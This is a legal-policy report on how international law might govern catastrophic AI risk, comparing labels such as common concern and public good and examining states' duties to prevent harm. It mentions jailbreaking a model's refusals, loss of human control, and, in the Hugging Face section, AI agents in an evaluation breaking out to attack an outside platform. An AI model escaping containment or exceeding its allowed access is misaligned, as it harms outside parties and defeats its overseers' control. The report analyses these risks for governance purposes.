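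States have mostly fitted climate engineering into older treaties on other subjects. Parties to the London Convention and its 1996 Protocol, which regulate dumping at sea, treated ocean fertilisation as possible marine pollution. In 2008 they agreed in a non-binding resolution to allow it only for legitimate scientific research. In 2012 an American entrepreneur and a Canadian village corporation put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. In 2013 the Protocol's parties adopted an amendment under which they "shall not allow" listed kinds of marine geoengineering without a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation. The amendment would be binding, but it is not in force because far fewer than the required two-thirds of the parties have accepted it.

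In 2010, the parties to the biodiversity convention addressed climate engineering more broadly, but in a non-binding decision. They invited governments to ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" until there is an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks, with an exception for small, controlled studies. The United States has never joined the convention. A 1976 treaty bans hostile uses of environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", but it does not restrict peaceful uses.

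Switzerland has twice asked the UN Environment Assembly, which includes all UN members, to study climate engineering. In 2019, it and several other countries proposed an assessment of the technologies and their governance, but Switzerland withdrew the text after the United States and Saudi Arabia resisted. In 2024, it withdrew a second proposal, for an expert group on solar geoengineering, because African and some other developing countries wanted the Assembly to support a policy of non-use. These countries feared that studying the technology would legitimize it.

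A large spraying programme to mask global warming would meet the usual tests for a common concern, although its purpose would be to relieve an existing one, climate change. It could shift rainfall over whole regions, and it would do nothing about ocean acidification. If spraying had masked a full degree of warming and then suddenly stopped, most of that degree would return within a decade or two, faster than many farmers and ecosystems could adapt.

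The incentives also differ from those behind climate change. Suppose spraying costs a large, hot country $10 billion a year and spares it $50 billion in damage. It gains by acting alone, even if weaker monsoons cost its neighbours $100 billion. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem, because the state that wants the most cooling can impose it on the rest. However, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard study that found rogue players unlikely to seize control of the climate. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, is more concerned that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage. Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, raised $60 million in private funding in 2025 to develop particles and a way to spray them.

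Lawyers disagree about what precaution requires here. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argue against development, outdoor experiments and deployment, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). They reason that only full-scale use could reveal the effects on the climate system, so any adequate test would impose the risks it was meant to measure. In a May 2026 working paper, the UN Environment Programme found the technology not currently viable but considered continued research under global oversight prudent.

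The argument about testing is convincing for effects on rainfall, which nobody can study on a small scale. It is weaker for narrower questions, such as how a particle reacts with ozone. As a legal position, non-use also goes further than the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, which treated precaution as part of due diligence. A government facing lethal heat could quote the opinion in favour of spraying, because the judges said scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventive action. Its neighbours could cite the same duty to prevent harm to oppose the spraying. Classing both dangers as common concerns would not settle which one a court should put first.

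### What mattered besides the wording

| Danger | Inspection | What states get for restraint or sharing | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | IAEA checks in non-nuclear states | Civilian nuclear technology | Plutonium and enriched uranium |
| Biological weapons | None | A general promise of scientific exchange | None, since microbes multiply |
| Natural pathogens | No inspectors; negotiators are discussing how to trace samples and data | Vaccines and money, if the annex succeeds | Samples, until someone publishes the sequence |
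| Solar geoengineering | None, though satellites could see a large programme | Nothing agreed | Aircraft that can lift heavy loads to about 20 kilometres |

Inspection systems tend to exist for technologies that require a scarce input, because inspectors need something to count. An inspection system for solar geoengineering would probably monitor aircraft rather than sulphur, which refineries produce in bulk.

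Powerful states have also moved faster when a danger reached them directly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout over much of Europe. Exactly five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and it was in force by the end of October. The convention was also easy for states to accept because it does not require them to close reactors.

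Among nuclear treaties, the clearest comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the agreement on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. In its preamble they noted that nuclear war "would have devastating consequences for all mankind", which is almost the wording of the earlier treaty. Under the 1987 agreement, however, the two largest nuclear powers destroyed 2,692 of their own missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The result was different because the terms required both sides to disarm together and allowed each to check the other. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

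## Which label fits artificial intelligence

It is less obvious what a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would cover than one on nuclear weapons, where inspectors can count plutonium. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a company produces by processing enormous amounts of data on specialised chips. People use "AI" to mean that file, the chips, the research behind them, the benefits of using the model or the harm it could do. A label that suits one of these may be wrong for another.

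Suppose a company in one state has trained a model that can design a virus deadlier than any natural one. The model's safeguards are weak, so users can get past its refusals with the right prompts, and a thief could copy the weights. No other state has a comparable model yet. The neighbouring states have no authority over the company, although a pandemic would reach them within weeks.

| Object | In this example | Is it possible to keep others out? | Candidate label |
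|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company's weights | Yes, until someone publishes or steals them | Common heritage or global commons |
| Computing power | Chips in the host state's data centres | Yes | Global commons, in some proposals |
| Knowledge | Methods for making such models safe | Not for long after publication | Global public good |
| Benefits | New medicines, profits | Mostly yes | Common heritage |
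| Safety | The absence of an AI-designed pandemic | No | Global public good |
| Risk | The chance of such a pandemic | No border reliably stops it | Common concern |

### Common heritage and the company's model

Khong and Mon (2023) make the case for common heritage in *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*. They want to treat the basic components of AI as an intellectual commons, free from the patents and copyright that restrict their use, so that more people could experiment with them and build useful applications. They discuss open-access and open-data licences as possible tools.

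They aim to widen access, which makes sense for a collection of medical images that helps software detect cancer. Applying the same approach to the company's model would give the weights to anyone who wanted the virus. Common heritage also involves more than open access. On the seabed, it includes a manager that decides who may mine, and for a dangerous model, such a manager would be far more important than wider access.

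Common heritage also requires that nobody appropriate the resource. When the General Assembly applied the concept to the seabed in 1970, commercial mining had not begun. The model and the chips already have owners, who have invested heavily in them. An international authority could take them over only with the host state's agreement, because the data centre is on that state's territory. Reserving the model for peaceful purposes would also be difficult if the company counted the host state's armed forces as customers.

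Joint management of AI has little support, even in forms weaker than shared ownership. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants but does not own them, and *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for anything "remotely as elaborate" for AI.

Sharing the benefits is the most workable element. The company can charge for access to its model, which would produce revenue to share, as a mine would. But states could agree on a levy, or on cheap access for poorer countries, without declaring the model common heritage. Vaccine manufacturers would likewise remain privately owned under the Pandemic Agreement's planned sharing system.

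Some proposals would pool ownership from the start by having several countries build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares such a project with one run by the US government alone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) A joint project would limit the power of any single country, have more legitimacy and be more likely to include formal benefit sharing. It would also be more bureaucratic, so it could fall behind competitors.

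A joint project would give the neighbours in the example a say in whether to train the model at all, but the host state would have to give up its lead to create one. Talks on the Baruch Plan broke down over when the United States would give up a similar lead. A project with a dozen members would also fall short of common heritage, because its members would own the model rather than humanity as a whole.

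### Borrowing the rules for global commons

In *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle* (2018), Tzimas proposes applying the legal regime for global commons to AI for a transitional period, although advocates of treating AI as a commons accept that a model is not a place. The law currently treats AI as property. Tzimas expects that fully autonomous systems will eventually need some form of legal personality, as companies have today. During the transition, a treaty would give increasingly autonomous systems and their creations the status of *res communis*, under which no one may own them.

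Tzimas gives two reasons. First, if a system invents something its programmers did not cause it to invent, a patent would give the company an unfair advantage over everyone else. Second, a technology with such large consequences is too dangerous to leave to private profit or the self-interest of states. The second applies directly to the company with the virus-designing model, while the first would matter more if the model had discovered a cancer drug.

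Other writers use the idea more loosely. Gill (2021), an Indian diplomat who later became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, suggests treating data and AI as global commons so that they benefit all of humanity. He sees fragmented AI governance as both a risk and a missed opportunity. *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig et al., 2026) argues that AI should be governed as a global commons through data, energy and computing power, which regulators can control.

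One objection to calling AI a global commons is that identifiable companies build it on national territory. States need joint rules for the high seas because no government has authority there. In the example, the host state could already send inspectors to the data centre or cut off its electricity. Calling the model a global commons would suggest that nobody is in charge of it, which could suit both the company and the host state.

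Whether something is a global commons may not depend on where it is, however. The New Institute's *Planetary Commons* reports a proposal by legal and Earth system researchers to extend the term to the natural systems that keep the planet stable, wherever they are. A rainforest inside one country's borders could then qualify. The International Court of Justice has already treated the atmosphere as a commons.

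But those natural systems qualify because everyone depends on them. Nobody outside the company depends on the dangerous model, and the neighbours would be safer without it. The model also differs from Hardin's pasture because one person's use of the weights does not leave less for others. The commons argument is stronger for computing power, which runs short. But people manufacture and sell the scarce chips, and the chips' owners can already exclude anyone who does not pay.

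### Safety as a global public good

Everyone depends on the absence of an AI catastrophe. In September 2024, a group of leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and called on the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels describes their statement as the first such consensus between scientists from East and West.

Six months later, sixteen researchers from institutions including the University of Oxford and Tsinghua University in Beijing examined how well the economic term fits. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) separates the good, which is protection from AI accidents and misuse, from the tools for providing it. If the company fixes its model, people in every country are safer, and nobody can withhold that protection from a state that paid nothing.

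Knowledge about safety may also qualify. Suppose a laboratory develops a reliable test of whether a model will help design a virus. One company's use of the test does not prevent another's, and once the laboratory publishes it, it is difficult to keep others from using it. Blomquist and colleagues accept that intellectual property rights can restrict such knowledge for a time. They expect it to spread anyway, partly because AI safety researchers have traditionally published their work openly. However, a company or government that sees an advantage in secrecy can choose not to publish.

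AI systems are different because their owners can exclude people from using them. A company can refuse customers, and its host state can ban exports. Blomquist and colleagues cite the Biden administration's moves in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology, which could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". They classify something that many people can use at once but an owner can restrict, such as an academic journal, as a club good. A model that a company keeps on its own servers fits that description. Chips, research money and skilled staff are closer to private goods, since a chip being used for one task is unavailable for another.

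An owner can give up the power to exclude others from an AI model by publishing its weights. A 2026 United Nations University report supports treating AI systems as digital public goods and calls for public investment in local-language data. This could help a country whose language commercial developers neglect. Publishing the virus-designing model, however, would make its danger as hard to contain as its benefits. Economists call something a public good because of its properties, whether or not it is desirable for everyone to have it.

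The term is most useful for explaining why companies and states invest too little in safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that they have an incentive to free-ride on others' investments. Suppose a six-month delay to improve safeguards would cost a company $2 billion and reduce the expected damage from a pandemic by $50 billion worldwide. The company would bear almost none of that damage, so it would have no financial reason to wait.

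The host state may have a reason to order the company to delay. If 6 per cent of the damage would fall on its population, the delay saves it $3 billion, and it gains by ordering the delay even if no other state contributes. Blomquist and colleagues call actors in this position a "privileged group". But if the delay would also let a rival state take the lead, and the host state values its lead at more than $1 billion, it will let the company go ahead. The rest of the world then loses $47 billion in protection.

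Blomquist and colleagues identify three difficulties with the framing.

**Diffuse responsibility.** Critics can now say that the leading companies and their governments should make AI safe. If safety is a good that everyone must help provide, those few actors may feel less pressure. Blomquist and colleagues therefore see advantages in starting with national rules. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the United States tightened its own regulation, which later contributed to international standards. In the example, the host state would regulate its company now instead of waiting for a treaty.

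Another difficulty is that safety research can make models more capable. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, may help overseers spot dangerous behaviour but also help engineers build a more powerful system. A company could share its emergency shutdown procedure with little disadvantage to itself, but its methods for making a model reliably follow instructions might be useful to a rival's army. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that rivals could share certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. Limiting sharing to these areas reduces the problem but leaves out much of the research on making powerful models behave as intended, which Blomquist and colleagues consider closely tied to capabilities.

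Safety requirements could slow poorer countries' access to AI, just as those countries feared that emissions limits would slow their industrialisation. A country with few doctors may rely on the company's model to diagnose patients. Shutting down the model would protect that country from a pandemic but take away a medical service it cannot easily replace. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that promises of future abundance will satisfy such countries if they have no say in the rules now.

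### The argument for common concern

Calling safety a global public good helps to explain why there is too little of it, but has no legal consequences. Common concern is a legal label, and Ahmad and Bogdanova propose extending it by comparing a new problem with those that states already recognise. They look at how grave and urgent it is, and whether states can deal with it without working across borders. For AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

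1. A severe AI disaster could harm every state.
2. No state can keep such a disaster out on its own.
3. States can govern the risk without pooling ownership of models and chips.
4. The common concern is therefore the risk, and not the technology.

The scientists in Venice supported the first premise when they warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity". The virus in the example would spread regardless of which countries use AI. The premise covers only the most severe harms. If a bank's software unfairly rejects loan applicants in one city, they have a serious complaint, but the harm does not threaten other states.

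*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) states the second premise in general terms: no country can address global challenges alone. This is plainly true of the neighbours, who can ban the company's products but cannot stop a thief in a third country from using the weights. Closing borders would at best delay the virus.

The host state differs because, for now, it can remove the danger by stopping its own company. This counts against the common concern label if a common concern must require joint action. However, the host state has this control only while nobody else can build such a model. Suppose five states eventually host companies like this one, and each company independently has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent a year. If one state makes its company perfectly safe,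 the chance falls only to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent.

States may also avoid strict rules because they fear falling behind less careful rivals, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains. So a single state can deal with one dangerous model, but lasting protection requires action by every state that could host one.

The third premise is the least certain. The Venice statement proposes an international body that would ensure states require companies to register their models, disclose information about them and accept tripwires (warning signs that trigger stricter controls). Developers would have to show their own governments that a system is safe. The company would keep its model weights and the host state would keep its jurisdiction, much as Poland keeps its coal under the climate convention. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, national rules could differ as long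 as states watch for gaps between them.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report's objection to relying on inspection alone also applies to AI. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but a copy of a model's weights fits on a few hard drives, and a training run that looks ordinary may produce a dangerous model. The scientists in Venice acknowledged that verification needs much more research, and they wanted funding for independent work on safety and verification to grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. Relying on verification is therefore a reasonable bet on methods that are still incomplete. If those methods fail, states would have a stronger case for joint ownership of the most dangerous systems.

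Calling catastrophic risk from AI a common concern has a practical advantage over the other labels because it is narrower. If states call AI itself a common concern, they give one another an interest in every hospital's diagnostic software and every country's industrial policy. The narrower label does not cover those matters. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal, likewise addresses global challenges from AI. States can use the narrower label and still treat safety research as a public good or share the profits from AI, because each arrangement applies to something different.

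### Objections to the label

Cottier's threshold requires the damage to be likely, and experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Defenders of the common concern label can answer that severity matters too. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths, more than the official toll of COVID-19. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle obliges states to act on potentially severe risks without conclusive evidence of how likely they are. States also recognised climate change as a common concern in 1988, before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment.

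Multiplying a tiny probability by billions of deaths could justify alarm about almost anything, so there must also be evidence of a plausible way for the harm to happen. In the example, the evidence would be a test in which the model produced a workable design. It is much harder to agree on evidence that a future system might escape human control. According to an opinion column in the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, nobody can show conclusively whether the greatest danger is mass unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. States can reduce this problem by naming the harms they mean, as the climate convention does, but they would have to negotiate the list.

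Another objection is that only a few states have much influence over advanced AI. If nearly two hundred governments declare a common concern but only one hosts the company developing the technology, most of the signatories have no system to shut down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that cooperation can also collapse when a new administration abandons the standards its predecessor negotiated, and an election in the host state could bring such an administration to power.

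The other states have some leverage. The Venice statement suggests making access to markets conditional on compliance with global standards, which would matter to a company that earns much of its revenue abroad. The most advanced chips also depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. For states without such leverage, the label would mainly support their right to ask what the host state is doing. Without that support, the host state can treat the company as a purely domestic matter.

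The label could also obscure who is responsible. The host state's government might say that a common concern needs a common solution and put off regulating until every other state agrees. Besson's warning about undivided responsibilities applies here, and so does the first difficulty that Blomquist and colleagues raise. The remedy is to assign tasks along with the label. In the example, the company would have to fix or withdraw the model, the host state would have to make sure that it does, and other states would share information and prepare for an outbreak. States would have to write this division of work into a treaty or find it in other rules.

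Finally, concentrating on catastrophes could draw attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. States can deal with many of these harms through their own laws, which is a reason to leave them outside the label, but they still need attention. Creutzig and colleagues argue for treating social, environmental and safety risks together, because they affect one another and share causes such as the pursuit of monopoly power. If the company in the example releases its model early to beat its competitors, it may also skip the checks for discrimination. A national regulator who enforces testing before release could catch both safety problems and discrimination, without waiting for other governments to agree on what counts as a catastrophe.

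## Whether states already have a legal duty to prevent an AI catastrophe

A government that has signed no treaty on AI may still have a legal duty to prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden derive such a duty from human rights. It might also follow from the customary duty to prevent significant harm, which the International Court of Justice applied to the climate in 2025. If either argument holds, there are already legal grounds for objecting to a reckless AI policy.

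### From precaution to the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reason as follows:

1. AI could cause human extinction, although experts disagree about how real the threat is.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from dangers that private companies create.
4. Precaution shapes this obligation, which therefore covers grave threats that nobody has proved.
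5. States must regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The first step requires only serious disagreement about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In a 2022 survey, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but critics of a Californian safety bill called such scenarios "speculative fiction".

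The second step extends the precautionary principle beyond environmental law, where it began. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology already apply it to human health. A WTO agreement on food safety also lets governments restrict a product provisionally while the evidence is insufficient. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden add that environmental law was always partly about people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns".

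The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in the main regional human rights treaties. It forbids states to kill arbitrarily, but that does not restrain private AI companies. States also have a positive duty to protect life, and the argument that they must prevent an AI catastrophe depends on this duty. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, said in 2019 that states must use due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can be in breach even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied the duty to threats that do not come from people, such as mudslides, so it could in principle cover an AI system that nobody controls.

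The Committee endorsed precaution only for environmental threats to life. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden extend it to AI by relying on the principle that judges should interpret rights in a way that protects people in practice. A right to life that applied only once a danger was certain would be useless against extinction.

The article bases the content of the duty on European cases about dangerous industrial activities. A state must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of these activities, but has some choice of means. It must also investigate and prosecute those responsible for deaths. The article does not propose specific rules for AI.

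### Does precaution require action or only permit it?

The second step is the most disputed. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded a year later that precaution in general international law applied only to the environment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* records both views in its footnotes but agrees with writers who see wider support. The International Court of Justice left the question open in its climate opinion.

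It is also unclear what precaution requires. In its weak version, it only justifies action that a government chooses to take. WTO judges have accepted, for example, that a state may base a health measure on a respected minority opinion among scientists. This would help a country defend a ban on a dangerous AI model against a trade complaint, but it would not oblige any country to impose such a ban.

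A much stronger version would make developers prove that a model is safe before they release it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden find this logical, because the developer has most of the information, but accept that it lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof this way in the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case.

The best reply to these doubts is that the argument doesn't need a free-standing precautionary principle. If a state has a duty of due diligence to protect life, it would breach that duty by ignoring plausible evidence of a deadly risk. Precaution then affects how much evidence is needed but doesn't have to create the obligation.

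Opponents also object that precaution could sacrifice the benefits of AI. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that these benefits are certain and large while the existential risk is speculative, so regulation should wait until regulators know more. Critics of the precautionary principle often cite the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks it can paralyse governments by forbidding every option. But for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, Sunstein supports a large margin of safety at the lowest available cost. This supports required testing more readily than a general halt to AI development, which would give up far more of the benefits.

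### What the human rights cases decided

Some of the case law supports the argument less than it first appears to. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee decided a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia over rising seas. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden cite the decision to show that a threat can count even if it is 10 to 15 years away. The Committee found violations of other rights, but it rejected the claim under the right to life, partly because that period still gave Australia time to protect the Islanders.

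In one European case, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. A government whose own tests show that a model can help design a deadly virus would be in a similar position. The tip is harder to compare with a future system that might escape human control, because nobody can yet inspect that hazard.

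Human rights law has the advantage that courts and monitoring bodies already exist to hear complaints. The European Court of Human Rights has jurisdiction over the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, and over France, where Mistral is based. But this route is weakest against the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and it never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Committee monitors.

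Victims abroad may also be unable to sue. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. It would probably also refuse to hear a Portuguese citizen's case against Britain over a model developed in London. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has taken a broader view, saying that a state can be responsible for harm in other countries that originates in its territory.

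### Applying the duty to prevent harm

The duty to prevent harm is owed to other states, so it avoids that obstacle. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) gives the most detailed account of the duty. The General Assembly took note of the articles, according to the United Nations. States have not turned them into a treaty, so they are binding only where they reflect customary law.

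| Element | What the 2001 articles provide | Does it reach AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The activity takes place on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control | Yes for domestic companies and data centres; less clearly for copies of a model abroad |
| Risk | A high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm | Yes, if there is enough evidence of the danger |
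| Kind of harm | Harm to persons, property or the environment, through physical consequences | Yes for a pandemic; doubtful for stolen data |
| Private firms | The state must regulate them and enforce its rules | Yes |
| Risk assessment | The state must base any authorisation on an assessment of possible harm abroad | Yes, through tests before training or release |
| Notification | The state must inform the states likely to be affected | Yes in principle, but it can withhold secrets |

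States have been liable for failing to control private firms since at least the 19th century. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to attack Union merchant ships. Britain argued that it had used the powers its law gave it. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal held Britain liable, ruling that a neutral state must amend its laws when they are insufficient. Likewise, a government could not excuse a failure to control AI firms by saying that it has no statute on AI.

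The International Law Commission says states must create and apply a suitable regulatory framework for hazardous activities, though they need not run those activities themselves. The required care rises with the hazard. Article 6 calls for prior authorisation of any activity that carries a covered risk, including activities already under way. For AI, this would mean requiring a licence to train or release a sufficiently dangerous model, but not for every chatbot.

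Companies may carry out the risk assessment, as long as the government appoints an authority to evaluate it and takes responsibility for the conclusions. If the assessment shows a covered risk, the government must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their response before authorising the activity. For a possible pandemic, that could mean notifying every government in the world.

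AI developers and their governments would be reluctant to share technical details. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, but it must provide as much information as it can. The commentary mentions a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. A government could therefore warn others that a model helps with biological weapons without revealing its weights or the prompts that exposed the danger.

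A state that has received no warning can ask for one under Article 11. It must explain its reasons and have more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". During the consultations that follow, the requesting state can ask the developer's state to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. If the consultations fail, the developer's state may go ahead, but it must take the requesting state's interests into account.

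### Does the duty cover more than the environment?

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion concerns damage to the environment, but an engineered virus could kill millions of people without causing any. Legal experts have tended to keep this limit when restating the duty. For example, the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, defines risk to include a "low probability of disastrous impacts", but only impacts on the environment of areas beyond national jurisdiction.

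Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that the duty to prevent harm is older than environmental law and grew partly out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They quote a member of the International Law Commission who led its early work on the subject and said in 1983 that there was "never an intention" to confine it to ecological questions. The Commission's 2001 articles list harm to persons separately from harm to the environment.

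This answer is persuasive on the basic duty, since it would be odd if the law protected a neighbouring state's trees but not its people. It is less persuasive on the detailed requirements, because judges developed the duty to assess risks mainly in environmental disputes over projects such as pulp mills and riverside roads, and have not yet decided how it applies to software.

The requirement of "physical consequences" causes a separate problem. According to the commentary, the harm must come from a physical quality of the activity. A stockpile of weapons is covered because it might explode by accident, but not because someone might later use the weapons in a war. A developer's government could argue that an AI model only produces text, and that any virus would result from someone else's decision to make it.

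Coco and Dias reply that the Commission limited its articles for practical reasons, and that the customary duty extends to at least some non-physical harm. They mention claims for the cost of relocating people and for anxiety about possible nuclear damage. The Commission itself says it left out harm from monetary and socio-economic policies to keep the subject manageable. A pandemic is clearly physical harm, so the dispute is about the link between the AI model and the outbreak.

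Another customary rule does not depend on this link. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The Court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that a state may not knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states". Coco and Dias explain that this rule covers private actors and applies where a government should have known what was happening.

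### How much evidence is enough

The Court could draw on decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and it required "stringent" due diligence from states, according to a commentary from the University of Auckland. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary far more and rest on much weaker evidence, so a judge could reasonably hesitate to demand the same diligence.

Under the Commission's test, a risk exists if a "properly informed observer" would have recognised it, even if there was no scientific consensus or the people in charge underestimated it. An activity that seemed safe at first can fall under the duty when new knowledge reveals the danger. States must also look for hazardous activities, so a government cannot escape the duty by refusing to test models. But it is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

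How much this test requires of states depends on the kind of AI catastrophe. Laboratories can measure whether a model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen, and a finding that it does would justify strong measures. The evidence on loss of human control is more indirect and partly concerns systems that do not exist yet. The duty most clearly requires governments to investigate and monitor that danger, and it would require more as evidence of the danger accumulates.

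As Völkerrechtsblog explains, the Court rejected a climate argument similar to one governments may also make about AI, that their own companies add little to a worldwide danger. The Court's reasoning would fit a race between AI developers, in which each company's haste puts pressure on the others.

Lawyers also disagree about when a breach occurs. Coco and Dias, in a 2021 chapter, say a state breaches these duties only once harm happens, which would be too late if the harm were extinction. The climate opinion supports finding a breach earlier, because the Court said a state can be responsible for a wrongful act that causes no harm. The duties to assess a risk and to warn others are also easier to enforce in advance, since a state has either carried them out or it hasn't. *Due regard for future generations*, an article on the climate opinions, adds that the rule against causing harm can reasonably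 be read to protect other states' present and future interests.

### A model that helps cause a pandemic

Suppose a company releases a model with weak safeguards, and a group in another country uses it to make a virus that spreads around the world. The company's home state had control over the release, and the deaths abroad are plainly significant harm. The state's main defence would be that the group, rather than the company, chose to make a weapon.

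That defence is weaker if the group queried the model on the company's servers, because the attackers were then using the home state's territory. A court would ask whether the government knew, or should have known, that the model could be misused in this way. Test results that the government had received and ignored would be damaging evidence. Its case would hardly be better if it had never required tests, because it has a duty to look for hazards.

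It would be harder to hold the home state responsible if the group had downloaded the weights and run the model on its own computers, because the state could no longer have stopped the misuse. A claim would have to concern the state's earlier decision to let the company publish the model without an adequate assessment, so due diligence matters most before publication.

The country where the group made the virus has a clearer duty. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prevent anyone from developing biological weapons on its territory. Since 2004, the UN Security Council has also required all states to prohibit private groups from making them. Neither rule mentions AI, but both apply regardless of the tools the group used.

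Citizens of the home state could also bring a right-to-life claim if their government had ignored clear warnings. Relatives of victims abroad would probably find this harder, at least before the European Court of Human Rights.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluation group METR (August 2026). The existing duties apply less easily to this real loss of control than to the imagined pandemic.

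The duty to prevent harm covers only effects in another state. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the incident was mainly a matter for American law. To invoke the duty, another country would have to show significant harm on its own territory, for example to servers or businesses. The right to life is not directly relevant, because breaking into a company's computers does not normally endanger lives.

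Even if the victims are abroad, the duty might not cover the kind of harm they suffer. Coco and Dias would include the interception of private data, and Walton's *Duties Owed* (2016) applies the duty to minor state-sponsored cyber attacks. But governments disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is legally binding. Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France are among those that consider it binding, while the United States and the United Kingdom have said that there is not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule.

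Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* identifies two further difficulties. The first is that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. This matters less here, because the duty concerns the government's own failure to regulate. The second is that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and agents may behave unpredictably. However, an intrusion is a fairly predictable result of a badly contained hacking test, even if nobody could have predicted the target.

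The break-in matters legally mainly because it will be much harder for governments to call a similar incident unforeseeable in future, now that they know agents can get out of a test and attack an outside company. It does not prove that the United States failed to act with due diligence.

### What recognition as a common concern would add

If states declared catastrophic risk from AI a common concern, they would further strengthen the argument from foreseeability. A government that had joined the declaration could hardly tell a court later that the danger was too speculative to investigate. The declaration would also give judges a reason to extend precaution and the duty to prevent harm beyond the environment. Associations could cite it when asking a human rights court for the kind of access that the Swiss women's group obtained in its climate case.

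The label's effect on who may complain is less certain. The 2001 articles give rights to the states likely to be affected, which for a pandemic or human extinction means all of them. The label would matter more where a danger threatens only some countries and others want to object on their behalf. Those others could object only if the duty were *erga omnes*, as the customary climate duties are. The International Court of Justice based those duties on the common interest in shared areas such as the atmosphere. AI models are not such an area, but recognition as a common concern could establish a common interest. A court would have to take that step itself, because the International Law Commission refused to derive *erga omnes* duties from the label in its 2021 atmosphere guidelines.

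Recognizing a legal duty to prevent an AI catastrophe would not limit the size of the models a company may train or require it to stop training them. Due diligence depends on the circumstances, so two careful governments could set different thresholds for the same danger. A limit on training would have to come from national law or a treaty.

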